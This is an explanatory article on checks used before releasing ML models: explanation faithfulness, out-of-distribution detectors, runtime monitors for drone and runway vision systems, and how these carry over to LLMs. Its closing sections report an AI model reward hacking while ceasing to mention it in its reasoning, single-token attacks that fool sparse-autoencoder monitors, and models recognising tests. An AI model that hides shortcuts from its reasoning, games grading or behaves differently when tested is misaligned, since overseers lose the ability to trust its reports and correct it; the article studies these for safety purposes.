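"Great" is the better explanation when measured by sufficiency, but "truly" is better when measured by comprehensiveness, because removing "great" has little effect while "superb" is still there. A team that chose the measure after seeing the results could pass either explanation.

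Measures also differ in which errors they count. According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), some penalize an explanation for missing important features, some for including unimportant ones, and some for both. A refusal notice that listed every feature in the loan file would avoid the first penalty, even if many of those features were unimportant.

Most of these tests remove or replace parts of the input, which can create inputs unlike anything in the training data. When Ralinirina and colleagues replaced 82 of 83 features with averages, they were testing the model on regions that don't exist. The drop in confidence may reflect how the model handles strange inputs rather than how it made the original prediction.

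A team can avoid some of these problems by trying the explanation method on a model whose reasons it already knows. Yeh and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures of birds and frogs with a caption beside them. One classifier relied on the picture and the other on the caption. They then asked 16 people to work out from the explanations which one they were looking at:

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct answers |
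|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Optimized for this test | 0.00 | 88% |

With two possible answers, people would get about half right by guessing, so the three standard methods gave them practically no information. Smoothing improved the measured faithfulness but hardly helped people. The method that worked had an advantage because the researchers had optimized it to predict the effect of hiding one half of the image, which is what people needed to know. Success on a planted example also doesn't guarantee success on a model whose outputs have more complicated causes.

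Researchers have shown that explanations can be deliberately made to look harmless, so none of these tests is enough when a developer wants to hide a problem.

A faithful explanation may describe a bad model, even when the developer is honest. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that training image models to rely less on shortcuts did not reliably make their explanations more faithful. It also notes that high fidelity alone doesn't show that a model uses the intended evidence. If an X-ray network relies on the letter in the corner, its explanations could pass all three kinds of test, so somebody still has to look at them and decide that the letter is not a sign of disease.

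## Why do detectors with good test scores fail in use?

An OOD detector can fail in use when the unfamiliar inputs it receives differ from those in its test set, or when an alarm threshold that suited the test data doesn't suit the new data. Even a detector that flags every unfamiliar input can miss most of the model's mistakes, because a model can also be wrong about familiar inputs.

### House numbers that seemed more familiar than the training data

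A generative model learns the distribution of its training data and assigns a density to any input, with higher densities for likelier inputs. It seems natural to turn such a model into a detector by flagging inputs with a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this idea on Glow, an image model that gives exact densities. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and another on pictures of clothing, then gave each copy unfamiliar images. The results are in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a higher density:

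| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

Both copies gave the unfamiliar images the higher density. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a gap of just over 1 bit per number adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The house-number images also had a higher density than the photographs Glow had trained on, which averaged 3.39 bits per number. A detector built on this model would have accepted the house numbers and flagged the animals. Two other types of generative model failed in the same way.

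This happens because an input can have a high density without being typical. Suppose a model describes each of the 3,072 numbers with a separate bell curve, centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In a typical image the numbers scatter around 0. An image of all 0s would be plain gray, which almost no real image is, but it has the highest possible density. Its log density is 0.72 bits per number higher than a typical image's. Other images with little variation also get high densities for this reason. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues trace the failure to the averages and variances of the two sets of images and to the curvature of the model's density.

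The failure occurs in only one direction. When Glow was trained on house numbers, it did not assign a higher density to the images of animals and vehicles. A team that tested only this pairing would have missed the failure.

Researchers then proposed other scores, such as the ratio of two densities or a measure of how typical an input is. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that density is the wrong starting point, because it ignores what the unfamiliar inputs look like. In their example, familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centered on 0, and unfamiliar inputs are numbers from one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers gives its highest density to 0, so a detector based on it flags numbers far from 0 on either side. Its AUROC is 0.86. A detector based on a badly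 wrong model centered on −10 would reach 0.92, because that model's density falls steadily from left to right across these numbers, and the unfamiliar ones happen to lie on the right. Choosing the better detector would require knowing where the unfamiliar numbers lie.

Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real image data. When they deliberately made a density model of ImageNet features less accurate, it detected unfamiliar images better.

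### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar test set

A test set can also make a detector look worse than it is. *In or Out?* (2023) showed that popular OOD test sets for ImageNet contained objects from ImageNet's own classes. When a detector correctly accepts one of these images, the test counts it as a miss.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images labeled unfamiliar, but 200 of them show a familiar object. The detector correctly accepts 190 of those 200 and wrongly accepts 80 of the other 800. Its measured miss rate is 27% (270 of 1,000), but its true miss rate is 10% (80 of 800). A developer who tries to lower the measured rate will mostly teach the detector to reject familiar objects.

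*In or Out?* cleaned the test data and found that many detectors worked better than researchers had thought. The paper also introduced NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), NINCO's creators checked every image by hand for familiar objects. A later set, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 hand-picked images in 637 classes. Some detectors still did poorly on clean test sets, however, and many combinations of detector and classifier failed even the simple checks that *In or Out?* calls unit tests.

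### Objects that never get a score

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) describes a further problem for systems that find objects in an image. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and names the object. A separate OOD detector then scores each box. If the object detector draws no box around an unfamiliar object, the OOD detector has nothing to score, so the object has no effect on AUROC or FPR95.

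In one example, the system overlooks camels and mistakes something else for a car. The standard test measures only whether the OOD detector flags the false car, but missing the camels matters at least as much on a road.

Montoya and colleagues ran a widely used object detector, trained on driving scenes, on the standard benchmark's unfamiliar images. The detector drew no box in 59% of the images in one of the two test sets, so the published AUROC and FPR95 values for that set cover only the other 41%. The benchmark also contained familiar objects, including people and dining tables.

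An OOD detector can score well even when the system misses most unfamiliar objects, if the score counts only those that the object detector found. Suppose a road scene test has 100 unfamiliar objects. The object detector draws boxes around 40, and the OOD detector flags 38 of them. That is 95% of the boxed objects but only 38% of all the unfamiliar objects. Montoya and colleagues therefore add measures that use the true positions of the unfamiliar objects, such as the share that the system finds and the share that it mistakes for a familiar class. They found that unfamiliar objects similar to known ones were easier to locate than very different objects, but also easier to confuse with the known classes.

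### What the learnability theorem rules out

Better test sets expose more failures, but they can't lead to a detector that works against everything. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) uses PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory to derive a condition that OOD detection must meet to be learnable, and proves that in several settings it isn't. Learnable here means that a single algorithm, given enough training data, gets as close as desired to the best possible result for every distribution in a stated range.

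The difficulty comes from training without unfamiliar inputs. For example, suppose the hypothetical lender trains a detector on household applications, 10% of which leave the employer field blank. Small firms sometimes apply on the same form, and they always leave it blank. The lender has no other way to tell the two apart, so the detector can either flag the blanks or accept them:

| In 1,000 applications | Errors if it flags blanks | Errors if it accepts blanks |
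|---|---|---|
| 1 from a firm | 100 | 1 |
| 500 from firms | 50 | 500 |

The best rule depends on how many firms apply, but the training data are the same in both cases because they contain only households. Any algorithm will therefore choose the same rule in both cases and be wrong in one of them, however many household applications it is trained on.

The theorem rules out a guarantee over a whole range of distributions, but it still allows a good detector for a particular one. For example, a lender that knew how many firms apply could choose the right rule. Fang and colleagues also point out that some of the conditions behind their impossibility results may not hold in practice.

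Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the requirement that one amount of training data be enough for every distribution in the range, which is called uniform learnability. Several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, where the amount may differ between distributions. This is encouraging for theory but less useful for a release gate, because a team that doesn't know which distribution it faces can't tell whether it has enough data. A gate can support a claim about the kinds of unfamiliar input in its test set, such as firms applying on household forms, but not about unfamiliar inputs in general.

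### A detector that never triggered when needed

Even a carefully chosen alarm threshold can fail. *Located but Not Releasable* (Xun, 2026) reports an extreme case in a small transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs. The model answers questions about made-up worlds of causes and effects. Each prompt lists observations of two quantities, X and Y, and asks what Y would be if someone set X to a certain value.

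In some worlds, a third factor makes the observations misleading. Similarly, in real life, patients who take a drug can die more often even though it helps them, because hospitals give it mainly to the sickest. On new worlds of this kind, the model tends to follow the misleading correlation. But a simple classifier can read the true causal structure from the network's internal values, so the model has the information but fails to use it.

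Xun designed a correction that changes the internal values to make the model use this information. The paper calls this step "release", which has nothing to do with releasing a model to users. Because the correction could harm answers that were already right, a detector decided when to apply it. Xun chose the detector's threshold using 40 calibration worlds, set a limit of 2% on false triggers in advance, and then tested it on new worlds:

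| Inputs | Share that triggered the detector |
|---|---|
| Familiar worlds in calibration | 0% |
| Misleading worlds in calibration | 50% |
| New familiar worlds | 6.9% to 7.3% |
| New misleading worlds | 0 of 2,400 answers |

(The abstract describes the calibration differently, but these are the figures in the detailed results.)

The detector thus triggered only when it should not have. Xun calls this "gate inversion" and concludes that the detector had learned to recognize the misleading worlds in the calibration set, not the need for a correction. Raising the threshold would have reduced the false triggers but could not have produced any correct ones. Lowering it might have caught some misleading worlds, but with more false triggers. The trigger counts alone don't show whether any threshold would have worked.

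The calibration was also too small to support a 2% limit. Only eight of the 40 worlds were used for validation, and some of those may have been misleading. If a detector wrongly triggers on 7% of familiar worlds, the chance of seeing no false trigger in eight is 0.93⁸, or 56%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% would take 149 familiar worlds without a false trigger. Bad luck in a small sample could therefore explain the false triggers, without any change in the data. It is less plausible as the reason there were no triggers on the misleading worlds, since the 2,400 answers came from 50 different worlds.

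The usual results did not reveal the failure. Because the correction never ran, it did no harm on misleading worlds, and the system performed as it had without one. Xun at first concluded that the correction had run but had not helped, and discovered the mistake only by checking the records of individual answers. A follow-up experiment applied a version of the correction to every input, without a detector. The constant bias in the model's estimated effects fell from 0.38 to 0.26, still far above the target of 0.08, so even a perfect detector would not have been enough.

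This is one small model in an artificial setting, so the exact figures won't carry over to other systems. But Xun's main recommendation, to count how often a detector triggers on data from where it will be used, applies more widely. The lender could do this without knowing which applications are unfamiliar. It expects about 100 false alarms a day, so a drop to 3 or a jump to 400 would show that the threshold no longer fits. A steady count would be weaker evidence that the threshold still fits, because the detector could be flagging the wrong applications.

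### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, question the goal itself. A safety monitor is there to stop wrong predictions, and they argue that unfamiliarity is only a stand-in for that. They define the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D<sub>f</sub> = {x : f(x) = the right answer for x}

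Everything else is out-of-model-scope. Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends only on the data, but whether it is out-of-model-scope depends on the model. An input can therefore be out of scope for one network and in scope for another trained on the same data.

A model can be right on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and wrong on in-distribution ones. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs in steps and measured a network's accuracy, which fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. The images already look different at the first step, but a detector that rejected them all would discard four correct answers for every wrong one. An ideal OOD detector would also accept all the originals, including the 6% that the network got wrong.

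To measure how much this matters, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which is easy in a test because the labels show where each image came from. It still missed some of the classifier's errors. In 18 tests with new categories, the median share of errors it caught was below 93%. It generally caught a smaller share for altered images and deliberate attacks.

Even 93% is flattering, because it depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Take a classifier that is right on 94% of familiar images and has no correct answer for a new category:

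| Familiar images | Images from new categories | Errors by the classifier | Errors a perfect OOD detector catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,600 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 700 | 14% |

In a setting where new categories are rare, a perfect score on OOD detection would leave six out of seven errors in place.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors on 54 combinations of network and test set. The results depended on whether they scored the monitors on catching unfamiliar images or on catching errors. One monitor, which checks whether the network's features fall inside boxes drawn around the training data, clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at catching unfamiliar images. A team that picks its monitor by OOD benchmark results may therefore not get the best one for stopping errors.

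### Detectors that answer a different question

Li and colleagues accept the goal of detecting unfamiliar inputs but argue that the usual methods can't achieve it, because a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. They trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The network had not needed to tell dogs from cats in training, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis detector, which relies on those features, had an AUROC of only 0.54.

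To estimate how well any such detector could do, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector is never trained on the unfamiliar ones. Even with the largest network they tried, the classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a more flexible classifier might separate the same features better. Their comparison with existing detectors is more convincing, since even the best of these did worse than the classifier. Much of the gap came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful features raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the best selection for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

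Detectors that rely on the classifier's confidence can also mistake ambiguous images for unfamiliar ones. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, each of which is an ImageNet class, so the classifier's confidence in any one label can be low even though the image is familiar. When Li and colleagues used confidence to separate photographs like this from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

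Each remedy tested has a drawback or works only in part. Adding an "anything else" class to the classifier helps if the examples in it resemble the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later. In one test, a network was trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans but had trouble rejecting hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on a broad set of outside images improved detection of most new categories, but it also cut accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects in altered images, where a correct answer was still possible.

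If the classifier mislabels the desk photograph, Guérin and colleagues would say a monitor should reject it, while Li and colleagues would count that rejection as a false alarm. A score based on low confidence may therefore detect errors quite well even if it detects unfamiliar inputs poorly. Which paper's criticism matters more depends on what the alarm is for. A lender that wants to stop bad decisions should measure how well the alarm detects errors. If its license covers only household loans, it also needs to detect applications from firms, even those the model would decide correctly.

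### Testing monitors against errors

For a team that wants to stop errors, Guérin and colleagues recommend testing whether monitors reject wrong predictions and accept right ones. This test works on most existing OOD detectors without modification and uses the labels already in the test data. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, takes the same approach, partly to avoid defining what counts as unfamiliar.

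It also changes how a team should build the monitor. The usual procedure treats all the training data as safe, including examples the model gets wrong. When Guérin and colleagues left those examples out, the box monitor caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were correct.

The approach has drawbacks for a release gate. A team must repeat the test for every new version of the model, since each has a different scope. The test also requires knowing the right answers, which for a loan may take years. And a test set of only familiar inputs would not measure errors on unfamiliar ones, so Guérin and colleagues advise including both.

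### Three monitors for a runway camera

Flight tests show that checking operating conditions can remove many errors. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) flew a drone over mannequins at a German airfield to test a system that looks for people on a landing site. The system's operational design domain (ODD) covered heights of 20 to 50 meters, speeds up to 10 meters per second and nearly vertical camera angles. The system found 51% of the mannequins across all the flights, and 87% when the researchers kept only images taken inside the ODD.

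On the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens, which blurred the images. The height, speed and camera angle were within the ODD, so checking them would have raised no alarm. Checking brightness, color saturation or entropy (a measure of how varied the image is) wouldn't have helped either, because they hardly changed. But the amount of visible edges fell to at most 0.01 in the blurred images, compared with at least 0.1 in the others. A monitor that measures edges could catch this fault, though the researchers found the difference by comparing the images afterwards.

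Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three types of monitor for a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle against the written limits.
- The OOD monitor checks the same four image properties as in the drone tests, and flags values that were rare in the training images.
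- The model-scope monitor checks whether the network's internal values for each runway it has found resemble those from correct detections in training.

They tested the monitors on 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. A prediction counted as correct only if the predicted box and the true one overlapped closely. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the error rate among the images that each monitor rejected. Without a monitor, the system was wrong on 20% of images, so a monitor that rejected images at random would also score about 20%:

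| Monitor | Errors caught per 1,000 images | Errors missed | Correct predictions rejected | Error rate among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 22% |
| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 | 21% |
| Model scope | 40 | 162 | 66 | 38% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 24% |

Only the model-scope monitor clearly did better than chance. Together, the three monitors caught nearly half the errors, but they rejected 408 of every 1,000 images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught 82 errors instead of 97. The gain from using all three is nearly the sum of their separate gains. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement one another, but it is weak evidence, because the same would be true of three random monitors. They also conclude that monitors with so many false alarms are not ready for safety-critical use.

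The picture changed when they degraded the images. These are four of the 16 conditions they tested, again per 1,000 images:

| Images | Errors without a monitor | Errors caught by OOD monitor | Correct predictions it rejected | Errors caught by model-scope monitor | Correct predictions it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 202 | 41 | 150 | 40 | 66 |
| Medium fog | 261 | 199 | 587 | 57 | 86 |
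| Medium frosted blur | 386 | 60 | 134 | 62 | 108 |
| Heavy noise | 816 | 816 | 184 | 47 | 85 |

Fog and frosted blur illustrate the argument of Guérin and colleagues. Fog made the images look very different but did limited harm to accuracy, so the OOD monitor rejected 587 correct predictions. The blur nearly doubled the errors without changing the four image properties much, and the monitor missed most of those errors. Under heavy noise the monitor rejected every image, which was sensible because four out of five predictions were wrong.

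The model-scope monitor did badly under heavy noise. It rejected 132 images but caught fewer than half of the roughly 108 errors that rejecting the same number at random would have caught. Dario and colleagues explain that the noise disturbs the network's internal values, which the monitor relies on. Another possible cause is that the monitor examines only the network's runway detections. If noise hides the runway completely, there may be nothing to examine, as with the ignored objects in the study by Montoya and colleagues.

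Dario and colleagues recommend using the OOD monitor first to remove clearly abnormal images, then the model-scope monitor for the rest. They accept that the first step will reject many correct predictions in fog, arguing that such conditions are rare. That argument would not hold at an airport with frequent fog. Their OOD monitor was also deliberately simple, so a better one might reject fewer correct predictions.

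### A monitor built on internal features

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues at Stanford tried to make a model-scope monitor whose decisions an engineer can inspect. They trained a network to locate the four corners of a runway, then broke its internal values down into 512 recurring patterns, which they call atoms. Each small patch of an image activates about eight atoms.

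Some atoms respond to features of the runway, such as its edges or threshold markings, and others to the style of the image, such as the color palette of one satellite service. Using images from four sources, the researchers labelled an atom as content if it was active about equally often in all four, and as style if its activity was concentrated in one or two.

The monitor calculates the probability that an image is within the model's scope:

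p = σ(b + β₁a₁ + … + β₅₁₂a₅₁₂)

Here a<sub>j</sub> is 1 if atom j is active and 0 if not, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The researchers required b to be zero or negative and every weight β to be zero or positive. The monitor is therefore biased towards rejecting an image, and each atom it finds can raise p but never lower it. Suppose b is −3, runway edges have a weight of 2.5 and threshold markings a weight of 2. Then p is 5% with neither present, 38% with edges alone and 82% with both. If the monitor rejects an image, an engineer can look up which atoms were missing.

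Training drove most of the weights to zero and left 34 atoms in use, 78% of them content. With these, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96, but the test was artificial. The researchers cropped landing photographs to keep the runway in view for the images the monitor should accept, and cropped the same photographs to leave out all four of its corners for those it should reject. The result shows that the monitor can detect whether a runway is in the picture, which is far easier than detecting whether the network has located it accurately.

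Landing requires an accurate position estimate, and according to Valentin and colleagues, errors of more than two pixels can put the estimated position of the aircraft off by hundreds of meters. On images with the runway in view, the network's median error was 1.9 pixels, close to that limit, and its average error of 4.4 pixels indicates that some errors were much larger. The researchers did not test whether the monitor flags the images with these larger errors.

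Reliance on content atoms doesn't guarantee accuracy either. They carried 82% of the network's weight and 80% of the weight in a second network, which started from random values instead of a pretrained model, but the second network's average error was 7.4 pixels. The labels could also be wrong. The researchers point out that if all four image sources show only clear skies, an atom that responds to clear sky would count as content. They also leave open whether the same atoms would appear after retraining. If they didn't, the team would have to select and check the monitor's atoms again for every new version of the network.

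## Do the two checks work for large language models?

Both checks are harder to define for an LLM than for a classifier, and neither seems to be a release criterion at the companies that build the largest models. OOD detection needs a description of familiar inputs, which is hard to write when the training data is as vast as an LLM's. For explanation stability, it isn't obvious which kind of explanation to measure. The Workday comparison of encoders and decoders used word attributions, which work when a model picks one category whose probability can drop. A page of generated text has no single number like that, so researchers also look at features inside the network and at what the model writes about its own reasons.

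### What is an unfamiliar request?

LLM developers usually don't disclose their training text, so a team building on someone else's model usually can't compare a request with the training data to see whether it is out of distribution. Even the developer would have trouble, because training runs in stages, from general text to graded answers, and each stage has its own distribution. The definition of out-of-distribution inputs for classifiers also refers to the correct answer for each input, but a request to explain a loan statement has many acceptable answers.

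A more usable reference is the range of requests that the product is meant to handle. Suppose the hypothetical lender launches a chat assistant for borrowers:

| Request | Probably familiar to the model? | In the intended range? |
|---|---|---|
| How do I change my payment date? | yes | yes |
| Write a poem about my dog | yes | no |
| What are the terms of the loan you launched last week? | no | yes |

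A detector that checks only the range would reject the poem, which the model could write well. It would accept the question about the new loan, even though the model may invent the loan's terms. To catch invented terms, the lender would need a second test, such as checking whether its own documents support the answer.

The lender could also use chat logs as the familiar data for setting an alarm threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card describes a test set of conversations that represent challenging examples from real use, although OpenAI uses it to test for disallowed content. A new product has no logs, and old logs contain only what people asked the previous version.

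It is tempting to skip all this and use the model's own probabilities. An LLM gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability p based on the text before it. The perplexity of a text with n tokens measures how surprising the text is on average:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p<sub>n</sub>) / n)

A detector that flags high perplexity would accept a message that repeats the word "loan" a hundred times, because each repetition after the first few is easy to predict. With a probability of 0.98 per token, the message has a perplexity of only 1.02. By comparison, a complaint in which every token has a probability of 0.05 has a perplexity of 20. The same detector might flag a message from a borrower who writes in dialect. The image model Glow failed in the same way when it gave images of house numbers a higher density than its own training photographs.

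False alarms also add up over a conversation. If a detector flags 5% of familiar messages and the alarms are independent, it will interrupt 64% of ordinary 20-message conversations (1 − 0.95²⁰). An AI agent may take 500 steps on one task. To interrupt only 5% of ordinary tasks, the detector could flag only about one familiar step in 10,000. To show that it meets this limit, the team would need about 29,000 independent familiar steps without a false alarm.

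### Explanations written in words

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RobustExplain*, tested the stability of written explanations for product recommendations. They gave an LLM a customer's shopping history and a recommended item, and asked it to explain the recommendation. Then they altered the history and asked again. The customers and the 200 items were synthetic. There were five kinds of perturbation, each at five levels of severity:

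- Noise adds one to five random items, as if from accidental clicks.
- Shuffling randomizes the order of part of the history, or all of it at the highest level.
- Dilution adds items from the categories the customer uses least, as when relatives share an account.
- Drift replaces up to half of the history with items from other categories.
- Missing values remove up to about half of the ratings, dates and category labels.

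With 20 customers, this produced 500 pairs of explanations for each model. The robustness score is a weighted average of four measures of similarity between the explanations in a pair, each equal to 1 for identical texts. The first compares word counts, the second sets of keywords, the third (BLEU) counts shared runs of words, and the fourth compares lengths.

| Model | Word counts | Keywords | Phrasing | Length | Overall |
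|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.638 | 0.512 | 0.405 | 0.742 | 0.532 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.612 | 0.489 | 0.387 | 0.721 | 0.519 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.583 | 0.461 | 0.362 | 0.698 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.579 | 0.458 | 0.358 | 0.695 | 0.492 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the explanations are moderately robust and that the largest model is about 8% more stable than the smallest. The largest model scores higher than the smallest on all four measures and overall, but the numbers can't all be right. Its lead is between 0.047 and 0.059 on each measure, so its lead on any weighted average of them must also lie in that range, but the overall scores differ by only 0.040.

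A bigger problem is that the severity of the perturbations hardly affected the scores. The average was 0.533 at the mildest level and 0.524 at the most severe. Under drift it fell only from 0.541 to 0.528, although up to half of the history was new at the higher levels. The researchers suggest that the models rely on broad patterns of preference. But an LLM usually chooses its words partly at random, so two explanations of the same unaltered history would probably differ too. The study doesn't report how similar such explanations are, so its scores don't show how much of the difference the perturbations caused. If two explanations of the same history also scored 0.54, the perturbations had almost no effect. A stability gate for written explanations would need this baseline, and the pass mark should apply to the drop below it.

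The measures also depend on wording more than on meaning. "You prefer phones to books" and "you prefer books to phones" have the same words, the same keywords and the same length, so the pair scores 1 on three of the four measures. The study calls the comparison of word counts "semantic similarity", which overstates how well it captures meaning.

One of the study's examples shows why a change in an explanation is hard to judge. A customer who mostly bought beauty products got a skincare recommendation, and the explanation referred to those purchases. After the researchers added sports items to the customer's history, the explanation also mentioned "active lifestyle preferences". The change would be an improvement if the sports items had influenced the recommendation and a fault if they hadn't. The LLM's prompt contains the history and the item but nothing about how the system chose the item,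 so even a perfectly stable explanation could be a guess.

### Features inside the network

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites an LLM's internal values as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label the features by looking at the texts that activate them, much as the Stanford group labeled the atoms in its runway network. If h is the list of internal values, the SAE calculates the features z and then tries to reconstruct h from them:

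z = φ(W<sub>enc</sub>h + b<sub>enc</sub>), ĥ = W<sub>dec</sub>z + b<sub>dec</sub>

The function φ sets most of the features to zero. In a TopK SAE it keeps only the k highest, and *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* points out that small changes in the scores can therefore alter which features stay active. In an invented example with k = 3, a borrower corrects a typo:

| Feature | Score before | Score after |
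|---|---|---|
| Loans | 9.0 | 8.9 |
| Complaint | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Deadline | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Politeness | 4.0 | 4.2 |

No score changes by more than 0.2, but "politeness" replaces "deadline" in the explanation. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studies how this problem worsens as TopK sparse autoencoders grow. It builds on *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), which examines whether a feature stays active on text with a similar meaning.

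Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for the worst-case effect of changing a single token in a text. They paired unrelated texts, such as a harmful instruction and a harmless request, whose active features overlapped by less than 30% (35% for their smallest model). They then changed one token of the first text to make its features either as different as possible from the original or as similar as possible to those of the second text. For a text of n tokens, they ran n + 1 attacks, one for each token and one that added a token at the end, and averaged the results.

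In one example, a single replacement doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. SAEs were vulnerable across several models and datasets, and the problem was not limited to the TopK kind. The finding is more serious because the explanation changed even though the LLM's own internal values hardly did in most scenarios. Li, Srinivas and colleagues conclude that SAE features may be unsuitable for monitoring models without further processing. Somebody could make a harmful request look harmless to a monitor that relies on them.

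This evidence is more about deliberate attacks than ordinary typos. Changing one token can also change the meaning a lot, although the attack assumes the change is slight. Some of the texts had only five tokens, and deleting a "not" can reverse a sentence of any length. A stability gate would have to check that each altered text keeps its meaning.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) offers preliminary evidence that ordinary edits also cause problems, because when researchers change a text's meaning in controlled steps, the changes in the set of active features don't match the changes a person would see. Developers designing a gate therefore can't assume that a small change in meaning should produce a small change in the features.

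Features can also be stable but incomplete. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used SAEs for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. On its test prompts, the share of variation in the model's internal values that the features missed ranged from 6% in the first layer to 53% in a late one. *PSF-Med* (2026), which studies medical image models that change their answers when a question is reworded, reports only 0.54% for one layer of a related model. The models and prompts differ, so a team would have to measure this on its own inputs. *PSF-Med* used its layer because the features there best predicted which answers would flip. A change in those features is a useful warning, and a team would lose it by training the change away to pass a stability gate.

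### When training penalizes the explanation

Many LLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out whether a model is cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to this reasoning. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task.

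The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The training run was small and not part of any production model. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

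If the 26% rise in signs of hacking means 26% more hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start the figures are:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The number of hacks the model didn't mention would have quadrupled, while the number it did mention would have fallen by only about 10%. The 61% drop was therefore in vocabulary, and a team that tracked only vocabulary would have thought the problem was going away.

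The Gemini case concerns faithfulness, but a stability gate has the same weakness. Suppose a team gives the model two slightly different versions of each task, both of which tempt it into the same shortcut, and counts how often the reasoning agrees on whether to mention it. If the model mentions a shortcut with probability p, independently in each version, the two agree with probability p² + (1 − p)²:

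| Share of shortcuts mentioned | Agreement between versions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 89% | 80% |
| 64% | 54% |
| 2% | 96% |
| 0% | 100% |

With a pass mark of 95%, the gate would block the model halfway through such a change but pass it once its reasoning almost never mentioned the shortcuts. Training the model to pass would make this more likely, since never mentioning shortcuts is one way to be consistent. The team could instead plant shortcuts and count how often the reasoning mentions them, but it should keep that count out of training. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

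Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and still better at it than any current model. Nobody knew about this related risk when the model was released, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

### Models that recognize a test

Test inputs may not represent real use, because a model can often tell that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in an alignment test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested.

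It is harmless for a model to notice a test if it behaves the same anyway. Anthropic looked for an effect on behavior using tools that read the model's internal state. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

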